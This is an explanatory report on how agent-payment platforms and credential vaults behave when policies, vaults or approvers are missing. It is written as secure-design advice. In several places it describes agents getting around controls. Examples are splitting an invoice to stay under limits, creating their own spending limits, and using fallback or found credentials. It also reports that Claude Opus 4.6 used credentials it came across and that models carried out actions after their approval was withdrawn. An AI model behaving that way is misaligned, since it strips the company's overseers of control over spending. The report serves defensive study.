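Screening works differently because the administrator decides what happens when it fails. DFNS can send a proposed payment to Chainalysis, a service that checks transactions for links to risky addresses. The screening rule has four switches, which cover transactions that Chainalysis cannot screen, unsupported networks, unsupported assets, and service failures. If a switch is on, DFNS skips the rule in that situation and the payment goes ahead unless another rule stops it. The rule triggers if the switch is off, as all four are in the sample configuration.

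Separate switches let a company allow unscreened payments for a known gap, such as an asset that Chainalysis does not support, without also allowing them during outages. The switch for service failures deserves the most caution because it covers timeouts and rate limits. An agent that submits a burst of payments might cause a failure that lets those payments skip screening.

To reverse its general default, DFNS recommends a rule that always blocks, plus separate rules for the allowed cases. This method is doubtful because DFNS states elsewhere that policies cannot bypass or override each other. Since no rule can grant permission, the always-block rule would seem to stop the allowed payments too, unless a filter excludes them. A recipient allowlist set to block looks safer, because it stops payments to any address not on the list and any payment whose recipient DFNS cannot identify.

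If an address allowlist is empty, DFNS treats every address as unlisted, so the allowlist rule triggers for any wallet activity. On Solana's platform, as of August 2026, an empty allowlist left destinations unrestricted. An administrator who emptied the list to stop an agent would succeed on DFNS, but on Solana's platform would allow the agent to pay anyone.

### When a price or a field is missing

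Cobo and DFNS handle a missing price in opposite ways. Cobo's engine first looks for a rule that covers the payment. It then denies the payment if it exceeds a hard limit, sends it to the owner for review if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise allows it. Dollar limits and thresholds apply only to tokens with price data. If the agent pays in a token without a price, a $1,000 hard limit has no effect, and the payment goes ahead as long as a rule covers that token. Cobo recommends setting such limits in units of the token, which need no price, and Ripple sets all its limits this way.

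Agents can also authorize transactions by signing structured messages, which may lack a field that a rule refers to. At Cobo, a condition that depends on a missing field does not match. The engine therefore refuses to sign if the condition describes what the agent may sign, but the message would skip review if the condition describes what the owner must review. Cobo is stricter about mismatched blockchains, and immediately denies a request that specifies a different blockchain from the message.

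With a raw signature, the engine receives only a hash, which reveals neither the amount nor the recipient. DFNS's amount and recipient rules trigger in this case. On the XRP Ledger, a blockchain that Privy supports, the engine has no decoded transaction for raw signatures. Rules for them can therefore use only general conditions such as the time, so a company that permits raw signing there cannot cap the amount.

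Privy simulates some transactions before it signs them. If the simulation fails, for instance because the wallet has too little money, Privy stops and reports the simulation error without checking the policy. No money leaves the wallet, but an engineer who sees the error may top up the wallet for a payment that the policy would have denied.

The policy guides from Fireblocks and Turnkey do not cover what happens when the policy engine cannot read an input. This matters for Fireblocks because its engine checks rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Suppose the first rule sends payments over $1,000 for approval and the second allows any payment to a listed supplier. If the engine cannot determine the value of a payment to a listed supplier and skips the first rule, the second rule allows the payment. If the engine stops instead, the payment waits. A buyer should ask Fireblocks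 whether its engine skips the rule or stops.

Companies often test payments on a network where tokens have no real value, but they can't tell from a successful test whether Coinbase's dollar caps or Circle's spending policies would block the same payment on a live network. According to Coinbase's June reference, its policy engine ignores dollar-value conditions on test networks. Circle does not apply spending policies to test wallets.

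### What happens when someone deletes the rules

An administrator in a hurry might try to freeze an agent by deleting all its rules. At DFNS, this removes every restriction. At Ripple, it mostly works, because a wallet that loses its last limit for an asset can send that asset only through a few operations that bypass policies.

At Fireblocks, custom rules replace the five defaults, and deleting the custom rules brings the defaults back. Suppose the company has one rule that lets the agent pay up to $1,000 and another that requires approval for larger payments. If the company deletes both, the agent can pay any amount to any approved address, including the packaging supplier's. To freeze the agent, the administrator has to write a rule that blocks it.

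Deletion also matters when a company only wants to change a limit, because Ripple does not let anyone edit one. To raise a limit from 5,000 USDC to 10,000, an administrator deletes the old limit and then creates the new one. In between, Ripple rejects USDC transfers unless another rule covers them. If both steps need approval, the gap could last for days. This is a drawback of refusing by default, though the company can plan for it by paying urgent invoices first.

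Circle also requires administrators to reset a spending limit before changing it. The reset returns the wallet to the default of 100 USDC a month, which is tighter for most companies but looser for one that had set a limit of 20. Changing a list of approved addresses requires a reset too, and until the administrator sets the list again, it would not restrict the agent, although the spending limits still would.

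In August 2026, administrators on Solana's platform could remove a limit by accident because each update replaced the whole policy. An administrator who sent a new allowlist without including the daily limit removed that limit. Solana advised developers to read the current policy first and send back the complete version.

### Who can get around the engine

Turnkey has the clearest exception. Its engine first checks whether a quorum of root users has taken the action and, if so, allows it even when a rule explicitly denies it. This gives the company a way to recover from a bad policy. It also means an agent must never hold root credentials, because if one root user is enough for a quorum, an agent signed in as that user is not restricted by any policy.

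DFNS does not apply policies to delegated wallets, in which the end user holds the authority to sign, so an agent that pays from such a wallet is not bound by the company's rules. Ripple does not check sweeps (automatic transfers that gather funds into one wallet), transfers authorized with a passkey, or some kinds of signing.

An agent may also be able to change the rules. According to Ripple's *Policy concepts* (April 2026), if a company has no group to approve policy changes, anyone whose API credentials let them create limits can put a new one into force instantly. An agent with such credentials could have a transaction refused because no limit exists, create the limit and try again. Coinbase requires an API key with a specific permission to modify policies, and a company should not give the agent that key. Circle confirms each change with a one-time code sent by email, which is weak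 protection if the agent can read that mailbox. Fireblocks is stricter because only the owner and administrators can propose changes, and an assigned group must approve them.

Coinbase lets a company set one policy for a whole project and another for a single account, and a conflict between the two is easy to miss. Within one policy, a rejection overrides an acceptance, but a matching project rule overrides any account rule. If the project accepts payments up to $10,000, an account rule that rejects everything over $1,000 does not stop the agent's 4,800 USDC payment.

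Permission to spend can also remain in force after the policy changes. On many blockchains, a wallet can approve another address to withdraw tokens later, up to a set amount. Circle checks the approval when the agent requests it and counts the full amount toward the spending limit. A rule written afterwards does not cancel the approval, and the approved address can withdraw the tokens without going through Circle.

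### What "default deny" covers

When no policy has been set (the table's first column), Fireblocks pays any amount to an approved address, and Coinbase, on its current wording, accepts the payment. Privy also allowed it when it last documented the case. For a policy with no matching rule (the second column), Fireblocks adds a final rule that blocks whatever the others do not allow, Privy defaults to denial, and Coinbase used to call its rejection of unmatched requests fail-secure. A buyer who reads "default deny" in a product description may therefore learn how the platform treats a supplier that the rules omit, but not what happens if an agent goes live before the rules exist.

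"Default deny" describes Turnkey and Ripple better, because both refuse in the first two columns, apart from their listed exceptions. It is a poor guide to the third column on any platform. Cobo uses the term and denies unmatched operations, but its dollar limits stop applying when a price is missing. DFNS doesn't claim to deny by default and allows everything when no policy is set, but it has the most explicit fail-closed behavior for amounts and recipients it cannot read.

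## What should happen when no vault is linked?

Suppose the company has written its policy, and two finance managers have approved the packaging supplier's $4,800 invoice. The payment still needs money from the funding vault and a bank password or signing key from the credential vault. A company can link one vault but forget the other, and each link can fail in several ways that need different fixes.

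| Vault | What is wrong | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Nobody has linked an account | Refuse, and ask the finance team to link one |
| Funding | The account holds too little money | Refuse, and ask the finance team to add money |
| Funding | The account belongs to the wrong company | Refuse, and ask the finance team to correct the link |
| Credential | The agent has no role that lets it use the payment credential | Refuse, and ask an administrator to assign one |
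| Credential | The credential has expired or someone has revoked it | Renew an expired credential if the permission behind it still stands; otherwise refuse and ask an administrator |
| Credential | The service does not respond | Retry a few times, then refuse and alert an engineer |

Most of these problems stop the payment by themselves because the money or the credential isn't available, but linking an account that belongs to the wrong company doesn't. Suppose the company has two subsidiaries, and an administrator links the agent that pays one subsidiary's invoices to the other's bank account. The supplier receives its $4,800, so the mistake may stay hidden until someone reconciles the accounts. To prevent this, the system has to compare the account's legal owner with the customer named on the invoice.

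A company might deliberately keep only a few hundred dollars in an agent's wallet so that a mistake cannot cost more than that. Automatic top-ups from the main account would remove this limit, so a person should decide whether to add money.

Expiry and revocation can look the same to the agent, since both leave it with a credential that no longer works. Software can safely renew an hourly token that expires during a year-long assignment. But revocation means that someone withdrew the permission, perhaps because they suspected theft, and automatic renewal would undo that decision.

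### Why a missing key stops the payment

A blockchain accepts a payment only if it carries a valid signature, and a bank requires proof that the account holder authorized it. An agent that holds the key can provide either one on its own, even if the company never finished setting up the agent. Under credential brokering, a separate service holds the key, and the agent can only ask that service to sign. The service looks up the key assigned to the agent. If nobody has assigned one, the service cannot sign and the payment fails.

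Without a linked vault, the service has no key and cannot sign, regardless of how the enforcement point treats a missing rule. Once a vault is linked, that protection ends and the service signs whatever its rules allow, so linking a vault does not make up for a missing policy.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious text can lead an agent to reveal or misuse its credentials. *SoK*, their survey of security for agents that trade and make payments, lists several protections. Multi-signature schemes require more than one key to sign a payment, scoped tokens work only for certain actions, and hardware security modules sign with a key without releasing it.

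A hardware module keeps the agent from revealing the key, but it will still sign a fraudulent payment that the agent is allowed to request. A scoped token limits how much such a payment can cost. A multi-signature scheme can stop the payment if whoever holds the other key examines it. The survey synthesizes other work and lists only one source as direct evidence for attacks that use a malicious prompt to reach a key.

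According to Mao and colleagues, the delay these schemes add may be incompatible with high-frequency finance. The survey's figures for other methods, used to protect blockchain trades, suggest what counts as slow in that setting. Private routing adds 50 to 200 milliseconds, and an auction adds 300 to 800. Delays of that size would not matter for an invoice due in two weeks, but if people hold the keys, a multi-signature payment takes as long as they need to respond.

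### Setting up HashiCorp Vault for an agent

HashiCorp Vault can serve as the company's credential vault. HashiCorp's *Secure agentic workflows* describes how to connect an agent:

1. An administrator creates a resource profile. It tells Vault which identity provider to trust (the service that confirms who a user or program is) and how to check that provider's tokens.
2. The administrator writes an access policy that lists the secrets the agent may reach and what it may do with them.
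3. The administrator creates an identity for the agent in Vault, attaches the policy, and links the identity to the agent's account at the identity provider.
4. The administrator enters that identity in Vault's agent registry.
5. The agent obtains a signed identity token from the provider and presents it to Vault with each request.

Vault checks the identity token and tests the request against the policy. According to HashiCorp's release announcement, Vault's own access token lasts only for that request.

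HashiCorp's *Policies* specifies that Vault denies any request that no policy permits, and that an empty policy grants no permission. In the setup guide, the agent's policy lets it read and list certain secrets, but when the agent tries to write one, Vault returns error 403, "permission denied". Under the guide's settings, Vault also attaches its default policy to the agent, so the company should check that nobody has changed that policy to allow access to payment credentials.

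The identity token can also specify what access a particular task needs. By default, Vault rejects agent requests without these "authorization details". An administrator can make them optional, as the guide's sample profile does. If a company copies the sample, an agent working on its own can use everything its standing policy allows.

When an agent acts for a person, Vault allows only what the person's permissions, a ceiling set for the agent, and the authorization details all permit, according to HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?*. If a finance manager can use both subsidiaries' bank credentials but the agent's ceiling covers only one, the agent can use only that one when acting for the manager. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* says the ceiling applies only to such delegated requests. If the agent pays invoices overnight under its own identity, the ceiling does not restrict it, so its access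 policy has to be narrow.

The registry accepts an agent only if the chosen identity exists, and it allows one registration per identity. These checks reject an agent linked to no identity, but they do not verify that the administrator chose the right one.

For payments, the sample policy has a more serious weakness, which is that it lets the agent read the secret itself. Vault's access token expires with the request, but a bank password that the agent has read stays valid until someone changes it. To keep the password away from the agent, the company can give the read permission to the program that submits payments and let the agent send requests only to that program.

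### How AgentCore payments links a wallet

AgentCore payments connects agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to stablecoin wallets at Coinbase or Privy. It became generally available on 18 August 2026 (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Its typical payments are under a dollar (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*), so it is not meant for the $4,800 invoice. The invoice agent might instead use it to pay a few cents for a database search that checks whether the supplier is a registered company.

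The developer connects AgentCore to the wallet provider and creates a wallet for the user, whose money the agent will spend. The user then has to put USDC in the wallet and grant the agent permission to sign transactions. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* says that payments fail until the user has done both.

An agent cannot complete either of these steps through Coinbase's programming interface, according to Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, so the user has to visit Coinbase's WalletHub website or a version of it that the developer hosts. AI coding assistants can carry out most of the remaining setup, but the automated process that AWS provides still pauses for a person to add the provider's credentials, and again for someone to authorize and fund the wallet.

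How long the permission lasts depends on the provider. With Coinbase, the user chooses 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with a default of 30. With Privy, it lasts until someone revokes it. A forgotten agent therefore loses access to a Coinbase wallet within 90 days but can keep spending from a Privy wallet indefinitely. The Coinbase limit can also interrupt useful work, because by default an agent stops paying after 30 days unless the user renews the permission.

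AgentCore acts as the credential broker. It stores the developer's Coinbase or Privy credentials and uses short-lived tokens derived from them to instruct the wallet provider, so the agent never sees the credentials. It also requires a session for each payment, with an expiry time and a budget. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that AgentCore checks the budget outside the model before it signs.

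The budget is optional, however, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*. AgentCore won't pay without both a wallet and a session, but if only the budget is missing, the agent can apparently spend whatever the wallet holds until the session expires. A developer who forgets to set a budget therefore won't learn of the mistake from a refused payment.

A budget also covers only one session. Ten sessions, each with a $100 budget, allow $1,000 of spending, so the agent should not be able to open sessions for itself. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an AWS article from the preview period, describes separate roles for this purpose. The role that configures sessions cannot make payments, and AWS intends that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it.

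### Retrying without paying twice

When AgentCore returns an error, the calling program has to decide whether to try again. AWS's *ProcessPayment* gives error 403 for missing permission and 404 for a wallet or session that does not exist. Retrying will not help in either case until someone fixes the setup. An internal fault produces error 500, which AWS calls temporary and recommends handling with exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt. The same method suits error 429, which means the program has sent too many requests.

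The program should check the error's name as well as its number, because some numbers have more than one meaning. Error 403 can also mean that the developer's Coinbase account lacks a required subscription. AgentCore returns 402 when a request would exceed a service quota, but websites return 402 to request payment from an agent. A program that confuses the two might mistake a quota error for a payment request.

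Retries can also cause duplicate payments. If the connection drops after AgentCore signs a payment but before its reply arrives, the program cannot determine whether the payment succeeded. A developer can attach an identifier that makes repeated requests count as one, but it is optional, and the sample code in AWS's *Process a payment* generates a new one for each call. If a developer places that code inside a retry loop, every attempt gets a different identifier, and the agent could pay twice. It is safer to create one identifier for each intended payment and reuse it for every attempt.

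If the service still does not respond after a few attempts, the system should refuse the payment unless the company has arranged in advance for such payments to continue during an outage.

### Fallback credentials

Developers sometimes add a fallback so that work can continue when no vault is linked, but the fallback can allow a payment that the system would otherwise refuse.

Without a linked vault, an agent may fall back on a key in a configuration file. AWS instructs developers who host their own Coinbase permission page to put an API key and a wallet secret in a local file. Coinbase notes that the same kinds of credentials, once stored in AgentCore, also work directly on the wallet. A direct payment bypasses AgentCore, so the session's budget and expiry time do not apply. The company should keep the local file where the agent cannot read it.

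A shared company card causes a similar problem. Suppose the payment program charges the card whenever an agent has no funding vault. The supplier gets its $4,800 on the agent's first day, and the finance team may not notice for months that nobody linked a vault. Any limits the company set on the unlinked vault don't apply to the card.

The agent might also use a credential that belongs to another service, such as the payroll program. Vault would then apply the payroll program's permissions and record the request in the audit log as payroll's. The rules for agents would not apply, because HashiCorp treats an identity without an entry in the agent registry as an ordinary client. Anthropic saw its model Claude Opus 4.6 use credentials it came across during testing, according to The American Bazaar.

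Error-handling code can introduce a fallback too. In AWS's add-on for Strands Agents, a missing wallet raises an interrupt, which pauses the agent until the application responds. AWS's sample code supplies a new wallet's identifier and tells the agent to retry. In a real product, that identifier should come from a person who has completed the setup. If the developer enters a shared wallet's identifier instead, every agent without a wallet will spend from the shared one.

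Removing a fallback from the code does not disable the card or key behind it. The company also has to revoke credentials left over from testing, and it can check for them before activation.

### An error message for the invoice agent

An agent may act on the error messages it reads, so careless wording can prompt it to look for a workaround. Basis Theory's *Errors and Recovery*, part of the documentation for a payment API, lists separate errors for a missing payment method, an unknown agent and an expired spending allowance, which helps a programmer see what to repair. For an expired allowance, the documentation advises creating a new one. An agent that receives this advice and has permission to create allowances could extend its own authority to spend.

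The invoice agent's message should name the missing link, confirm that no money has moved, and identify who will fix the problem. It should leave out account numbers, balances, key names and file locations, along with any mention of other ways to pay. Engineers can find the technical details in a log that the agent cannot read. The message can also tell the agent to wait, although the enforcement point still has to block further attempts in case the agent ignores that instruction. For the packaging supplier's invoice, it could read:

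> The $4,800 invoice was not paid because this agent has no linked funding vault. No money has moved. The finance team has received a request to link a vault. Until they confirm the link, leave this invoice unpaid and continue with other invoices. Error code: FUNDING_VAULT_NOT_LINKED.

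## What should happen when nobody is assigned to approve a payment?

With both vaults linked, the packaging supplier's $4,800 invoice still needs approval from two of the three finance managers. If the approval route is faulty, the payment may wait for approvers who do not exist, or go out without approval.

### Faults in an approval route

| Fault | Secure outcome |
|---|---|
| The rule names no approver | Refuse, and ask the policy's owner to name approvers |
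| The rule names a group with no members | Refuse, and ask the policy's owner to fill the group |
| The quorum is larger than the group | Reject the rule when someone tries to save it; if the group shrinks later, refuse the payments it covers |
| Two rules name different approvers | Require both sets of approvals, or refuse if that is impossible |
| An approver is also the requester | Ignore that approval, and refuse if the others cannot reach the quorum |
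| An approver never answers | Refuse when the time limit passes |

Software can easily treat "no approver named" as "no approval needed". In Ripple Custody, a different product from the Ripple wallets described earlier, the software approves a request automatically if an administrator omits the approval steps, according to Ripple. If she includes an empty list of steps, written as a pair of brackets, the software rejects the request.

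DFNS similarly lets anyone in the organization approve when the approver field is empty, but it will not save a rule whose list of named approvers is empty. To hold activity until the company has chosen someone, DFNS suggests listing at least one approver, blocking the activity, or leaving the policy inactive. Leaving it inactive looks unsafe for payments, because DFNS allows any activity that no policy restricts.

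DFNS also refuses to save a rule if its quorum exceeds the number of people it names, such as a rule that requires three approvals from two managers. It counts each person once, whether they are a named user or an active member of a named group, and excludes any service accounts (accounts for programs) in those groups. DFNS runs this check when someone creates or updates the rule, but approvals depend on the group's current membership. If a rule requires two approvals from a group of three finance managers and two of them later leave, the remaining manager cannot meet the quorum alone.

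For payment rules, the check also doesn't require a spare approver for when one of the approvers makes the request. DFNS does not let people approve their own requests unless the rule permits it, and it warns that if a CEO is the only approver for transfers and requests one himself, nobody can approve it. But rules that govern policy changes normally need at least one more approver than the quorum, so that the company can still fix its own policies.

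When a quorum becomes impossible, the system doesn't need to wait for the deadline. Ripple's wallet product already rejects a new policy if so many approvers skip the request that the rest can't reach the required number. The same rule would suit payments, because the finance team would learn about the problem while it can still pay the invoice on time.

Conflicting rules are harder to notice because each looks complete. Suppose one rule requires two finance managers to approve payments over $1,000, and another requires the purchasing manager to approve payments to new suppliers. Ripple Custody applies only the matching rule with the highest rank. If the purchasing rule ranks higher, a new supplier's $4,800 invoice doesn't need the finance managers' approval. To require both approvals, the company has to combine them in a single rule.

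### A hold that never ends

If a DFNS rule sets no time limit, a held payment never expires. Cloudflare, which provides tools for building agents, lists "months or years" as the typical wait for one kind of approval. A wait that long may suit a long project but is dangerous for an invoice.

If a payment is held with no time limit, nobody has approved or refused it, and someone can still release the money. The supplier may complain after a month, and the finance team may then pay the invoice by hand. If a manager approves a backlog of old requests half a year later, the company pays twice.

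With a time limit, the system refuses any request that nobody answers in time, and people can see that refusal and act on it. Before the limit passes, the system can send the request to a deputy the company has named in advance. Expiry should never count as approval, because an attacker could then get a payment approved just by submitting the request while the managers are on holiday.

### A held payment at Cobo

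Suppose the company pays the invoice from a Cobo wallet with an approval threshold of 1,000 USDC. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent requests a transfer of 4,800 USDC and attaches an identifier, such as the invoice number.
2. The policy engine holds the payment. It returns a pending status and the held operation's own number to the agent.
3. The wallet's owner receives a notification on her phone. According to Cobo, the app shows the amount and token, the destination address, the reason for the hold and the time of the request.
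4. The agent's program pauses this task and polls, meaning that it asks for the operation's status from time to time.
5. If the owner approves, Cobo executes the payment automatically. If she rejects it, the agent receives an explanation. If she does nothing, the request expires and Cobo notifies the agent.

Only the owner can approve, so this flow does not provide the quorum of two that the company wants. But every held operation has an expiry time, so none can be held indefinitely.

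The agent may resubmit an expired request. If it does so automatically each time, a request the owner never answers is never closed for good, and in practice the payment stays on hold indefinitely. A person should decide whether to resubmit, or the program should stop after one more attempt.

Resubmission also complicates the protection against duplicate payments. According to Cobo's *Transfers* guide, reusing an identifier returns the original operation. If the original request has expired, the program may just get that expired request back, so it probably needs a new identifier. It should create one only after confirming that the first request ended without a payment. Cobo's sample code for a held payment omits the identifier, so a developer who copies it loses the protection.

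Cobo's *Get pending operation* reference includes "expired" in its written description of the possible statuses but not in the formal list that programs use, so a program built from that list may not recognize an expired request. A program that receives an unfamiliar status should not record the invoice as paid or pay it again until someone has checked.

### What the agent may do while it waits

The agent can work on other invoices and answer the supplier's questions, but it should not look for another way to make the unapproved payment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests and then watched it continue by a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended boundary.

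The agent could get around the payment limit by splitting the $4,800 into five payments of $960, each below the $1,000 that it may pay without asking. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, because it has learned that small payments succeed and large ones stall.

Limits on cumulative spending catch this if they cover a long enough period. Cobo can count spending over an hour, a day, 7 days or 30 days. A daily limit of $1,000 would still let the agent make the five payments over five days, while the same limit over 30 days would stop the second one. An agent with two wallets can also get around a limit that covers only one wallet by dividing a payment between them. DFNS adds up spending separately for each wallet, and Ripple's wallet policies each cover one wallet.

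A person reviewing the payments one at a time could also miss the split. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing reviewers what a pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones. A manager reviewing the fifth $960 payment would then see that it completes a $4,800 payment to the packaging supplier. The paper reports that its monitor sharply reduced harmful actions when it could block them.

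### When the agent's request counts as an approval

Ripple Custody counts the person who submits a user-signed request (the "maker") as the first approver. With a quorum of two, a finance manager who requests the $4,800 payment needs one colleague to approve it. Two people have then considered the payment, which is what most companies mean by a quorum of two.

If the agent has the finance-manager role when it submits the same request, the request counts as one of the two required approvals. One manager's approval then completes the quorum, so only one person has considered the payment. With a quorum of one, the agent's request is enough to approve the payment without any person considering it.

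Under Ripple's rules, the company could solve this by creating a separate role for the agent. The first approval step would require one approval from that role, which the agent's request supplies, and the next would require two finance managers. Removing the agent's finance-manager role alone would not be enough, because the maker must hold the role that the first step requires. Raising the quorum to three would work less well, because a manager's own request would then need approval from two colleagues.

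Ripple Custody also accepts system-signed requests, which a program submits without a user's signature. These requests don't count as approvals, so a quorum of two requires two people. Omitting the approval steps from a rule for system-signed requests is dangerous because the payment then goes out automatically.

DFNS takes the opposite approach and does not count approvals from the requester or from service accounts unless the company allows them. If the agent has a service account, a quorum of two therefore requires two people by default.

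At Cobo, the agent may be its own approver. The agent owns a new wallet until someone pairs the wallet with Cobo's app, and Cobo's *Approve pending operation* reference confirms that the owner approves held payments. Cobo's *Pacts* guide adds that pacts take effect automatically before pairing. A company should therefore pair the wallet before putting in any money. Otherwise, the agent can release its own held payments, even though the log shows a hold.

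### Tying an approval to one payment

Suppose two managers approve the $4,800 on Monday and the payment goes out on Wednesday. On Tuesday, an email arrives with new bank details for the supplier, or the purchasing team blocks the supplier over a faulty delivery, or one of the managers withdraws her approval. If the system records only that the managers approved the invoice, the payment may go ahead in all three cases, and in the first it may go to a fraudster.

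An approval therefore has to specify the payee, the account, the amount, the invoice and a time when it lapses. The system also has to check the approval again when the money leaves. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what such a check needs. For the invoice, it would require that:

- the managers' approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it, such as the supplier's good standing, are still true;
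- any steps that must come first are complete;
- the payment matches the approved one exactly;
- nobody has canceled the process that is making the payment.

All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the managers approve an invoice, then approve the supplier's corrected version, but later withdraw the second approval. If the system checks separately whether an approval is in force and whether someone approved the current version, both checks pass even though no approval in force covers the corrected invoice.

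Failures of this kind occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories in which an agent product did something the approval did not cover. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval. The coding tool Cursor, for example, ran a command with arguments hidden from the user who approved it. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common the problem is.

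Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a toolkit for building agents that can pause an action until a person approves it. Five models worked on support tickets, and after a model requested an action, the approval or the facts behind it changed. LangChain carried out all 28 ticket changes that no longer had valid approval. With the extra check, the system refused all 28 in matching runs. The models had no turn between when the approval became invalid and when the action ran, so a more careful model could not have prevented the failures.

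Even when a model does have a turn, it may not check whether an approval still holds. In another test, approvals or related facts changed during 36 runs for each model. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized action in 25 of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the system notified them, the counts fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agents should receive such notices, but a manager can withdraw approval after the last notice is sent, so the enforcement point still needs to check the approval itself.

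That check must happen in the same step as the payment. When Santos-Grueiro's program checked first and acted afterwards, it didn't notice when people withdrew approvals in between. The remedy was a permit similar to Faramesh's signed approvals. It covers one exact action and expires soon, and the service uses it up in the same step as the change. The whole process took roughly 50 milliseconds. A permit remains valid until it expires, even if a manager withdraws her approval, so it should expire quickly. Banks and blockchains will not check a company's internal permits, so the program that signs or submits the payment must check them.

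Approving several payments together creates a related problem. Suppose the supplier has received $12,000 this month, the cap is $20,000, and the managers approve two invoices of $4,800. Each fits under the cap when they approve it, but paying both would bring the total to $21,600. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models grouped two changes where making the first invalidated the approval for the second. In every case, LangChain made the second change and the protected version refused it.

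A check can also be too strict. The tests tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused refusals for every model. A payment approval should depend on the bank account and the amount, not on an internal note about the delivery. If something important changes, the managers don't always need to start again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes requesting approval only for the part that changed. If a $120 fare exceeds an approved limit of $100, the system requests approval only for the extra $20 and keeps the rest of the approval.

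None of these checks helps if the managers could not see what they were approving. According to *Approval Laundering* (2026), the method in Weng's *What you approve is what executes* (2026) shows the approver every security-relevant fact that an analysis program can reliably extract from the action. If the program cannot classify something, the method marks it as high-risk or impossible to inspect, so an unreadable payment looks alarming instead of routine. A payment system needs to tie approval to the exact action and to require that the approval still be in force when the action happens. Santos-Grueiro's comparison credits Weng's method with only the first.

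After the payment, the company can compare the result with the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a system that makes this comparison for changes to business records and stops later work if the two do not match. Across 12 tasks, the system accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault. The company may be unable to reverse a bank payment by then, but the comparison can still stop the agent from marking the invoice as paid when the money went to the wrong account.

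### How carefully people approve

Even a well-recorded approval is worth little if the manager did not read the request. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

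In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a finance manager might take more care with her company's money. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes did not change.

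*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports on 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. About a third of the group (11 of 34) approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. That rate is lower than the one for dangerous commands, perhaps because anyone can understand a lounge pass.

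These results support a serious objection to holding every unclear payment. If the finance managers receive 300 requests a month, they may approve almost all of them out of habit, and the log will show human approval for payments that nobody examined. People may also turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it analyzes, including 80 in which actions went through without a prompt. In some of those 80, users had turned prompts off because they faced hundreds in a session.

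The usual reply is that rules should shrink the queue first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes blocking what is clearly forbidden, then approving what is clearly low-risk, and sending only the rest to a person. If 260 of the 300 invoices are small bills from listed suppliers, the managers have 40 left to read.

The permission study complicates this reply. Some participants wrote their own rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually. Of 31 participants, 19 approved the lounge pass. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the difficult decisions while the agent was running.

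The comparison is limited because participants who had chosen "never" did not see the actions they had already ruled out, which may have left a more permissive group answering the requests. The sessions also included only about two minutes of decisions, too little to show whether a smaller queue prevents the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. Still, the study undermines the idea that writing rules is enough. A rule set to "ask" leaves each decision to be made later, so a company that writes mostly such rules does not shrink its queue.

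The form of approval requests may matter as much as how many there are. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than caution, but they show that people will push back when they have something meaningful to judge. A finance manager should see the supplier, the amount, the destination account and the reason for the hold, and any change since the last payment should be obvious.

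Many unclear cases should not go to managers, because a manager cannot replace a missing ledger total or approve a payment on behalf of an approval group that has no members. Holding a payment makes sense when a person can judge something the rules don't cover, such as whether the company ordered $4,800 of packaging.

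## How are safe defaults set and tested before an agent goes live?

A company can keep the agent inactive until every part of the setup is in place, then break each part on purpose and check whether payments stop. This can reveal problems such as an empty approval group before a real invoice arrives.

### From created to active

Onboarding is safer as a series of states that the agent enters in a fixed order. For the invoice agent, the order could be:

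| State | What the company has done | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Installed the agent and named an employee who answers for it | Read invoices |
| Identified | Verified the agent's identity and which subsidiary it acts for | Sign in under its own name |
| Governed | Written the policy and filled the approver group | Ask the policy engine what it would decide |
| Linked | Linked both vaults and added a few dollars | Make test payments to the company's own account |
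| Tested | Run the refusal tests | Nothing new |
| Active | Had a second person confirm the results, then added the working balance | Pay suppliers |

The company sets the policy before it funds the wallet because, on some platforms, a funded wallet with no policy can pay anyone. PolicyLayer lists its steps in the same order. It also advertises that templates can get an agent ready in minutes. Software can create a wallet that quickly, but the company still has to decide who may approve a $4,800 payment.

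The agent may enter the last state only if it meets the activation condition:

active ⇔ (identity verified) and (both vaults linked) and (policy non-empty) and (approvers other than the requester ≥ quorum) and (refusal tests passed for the current configuration)

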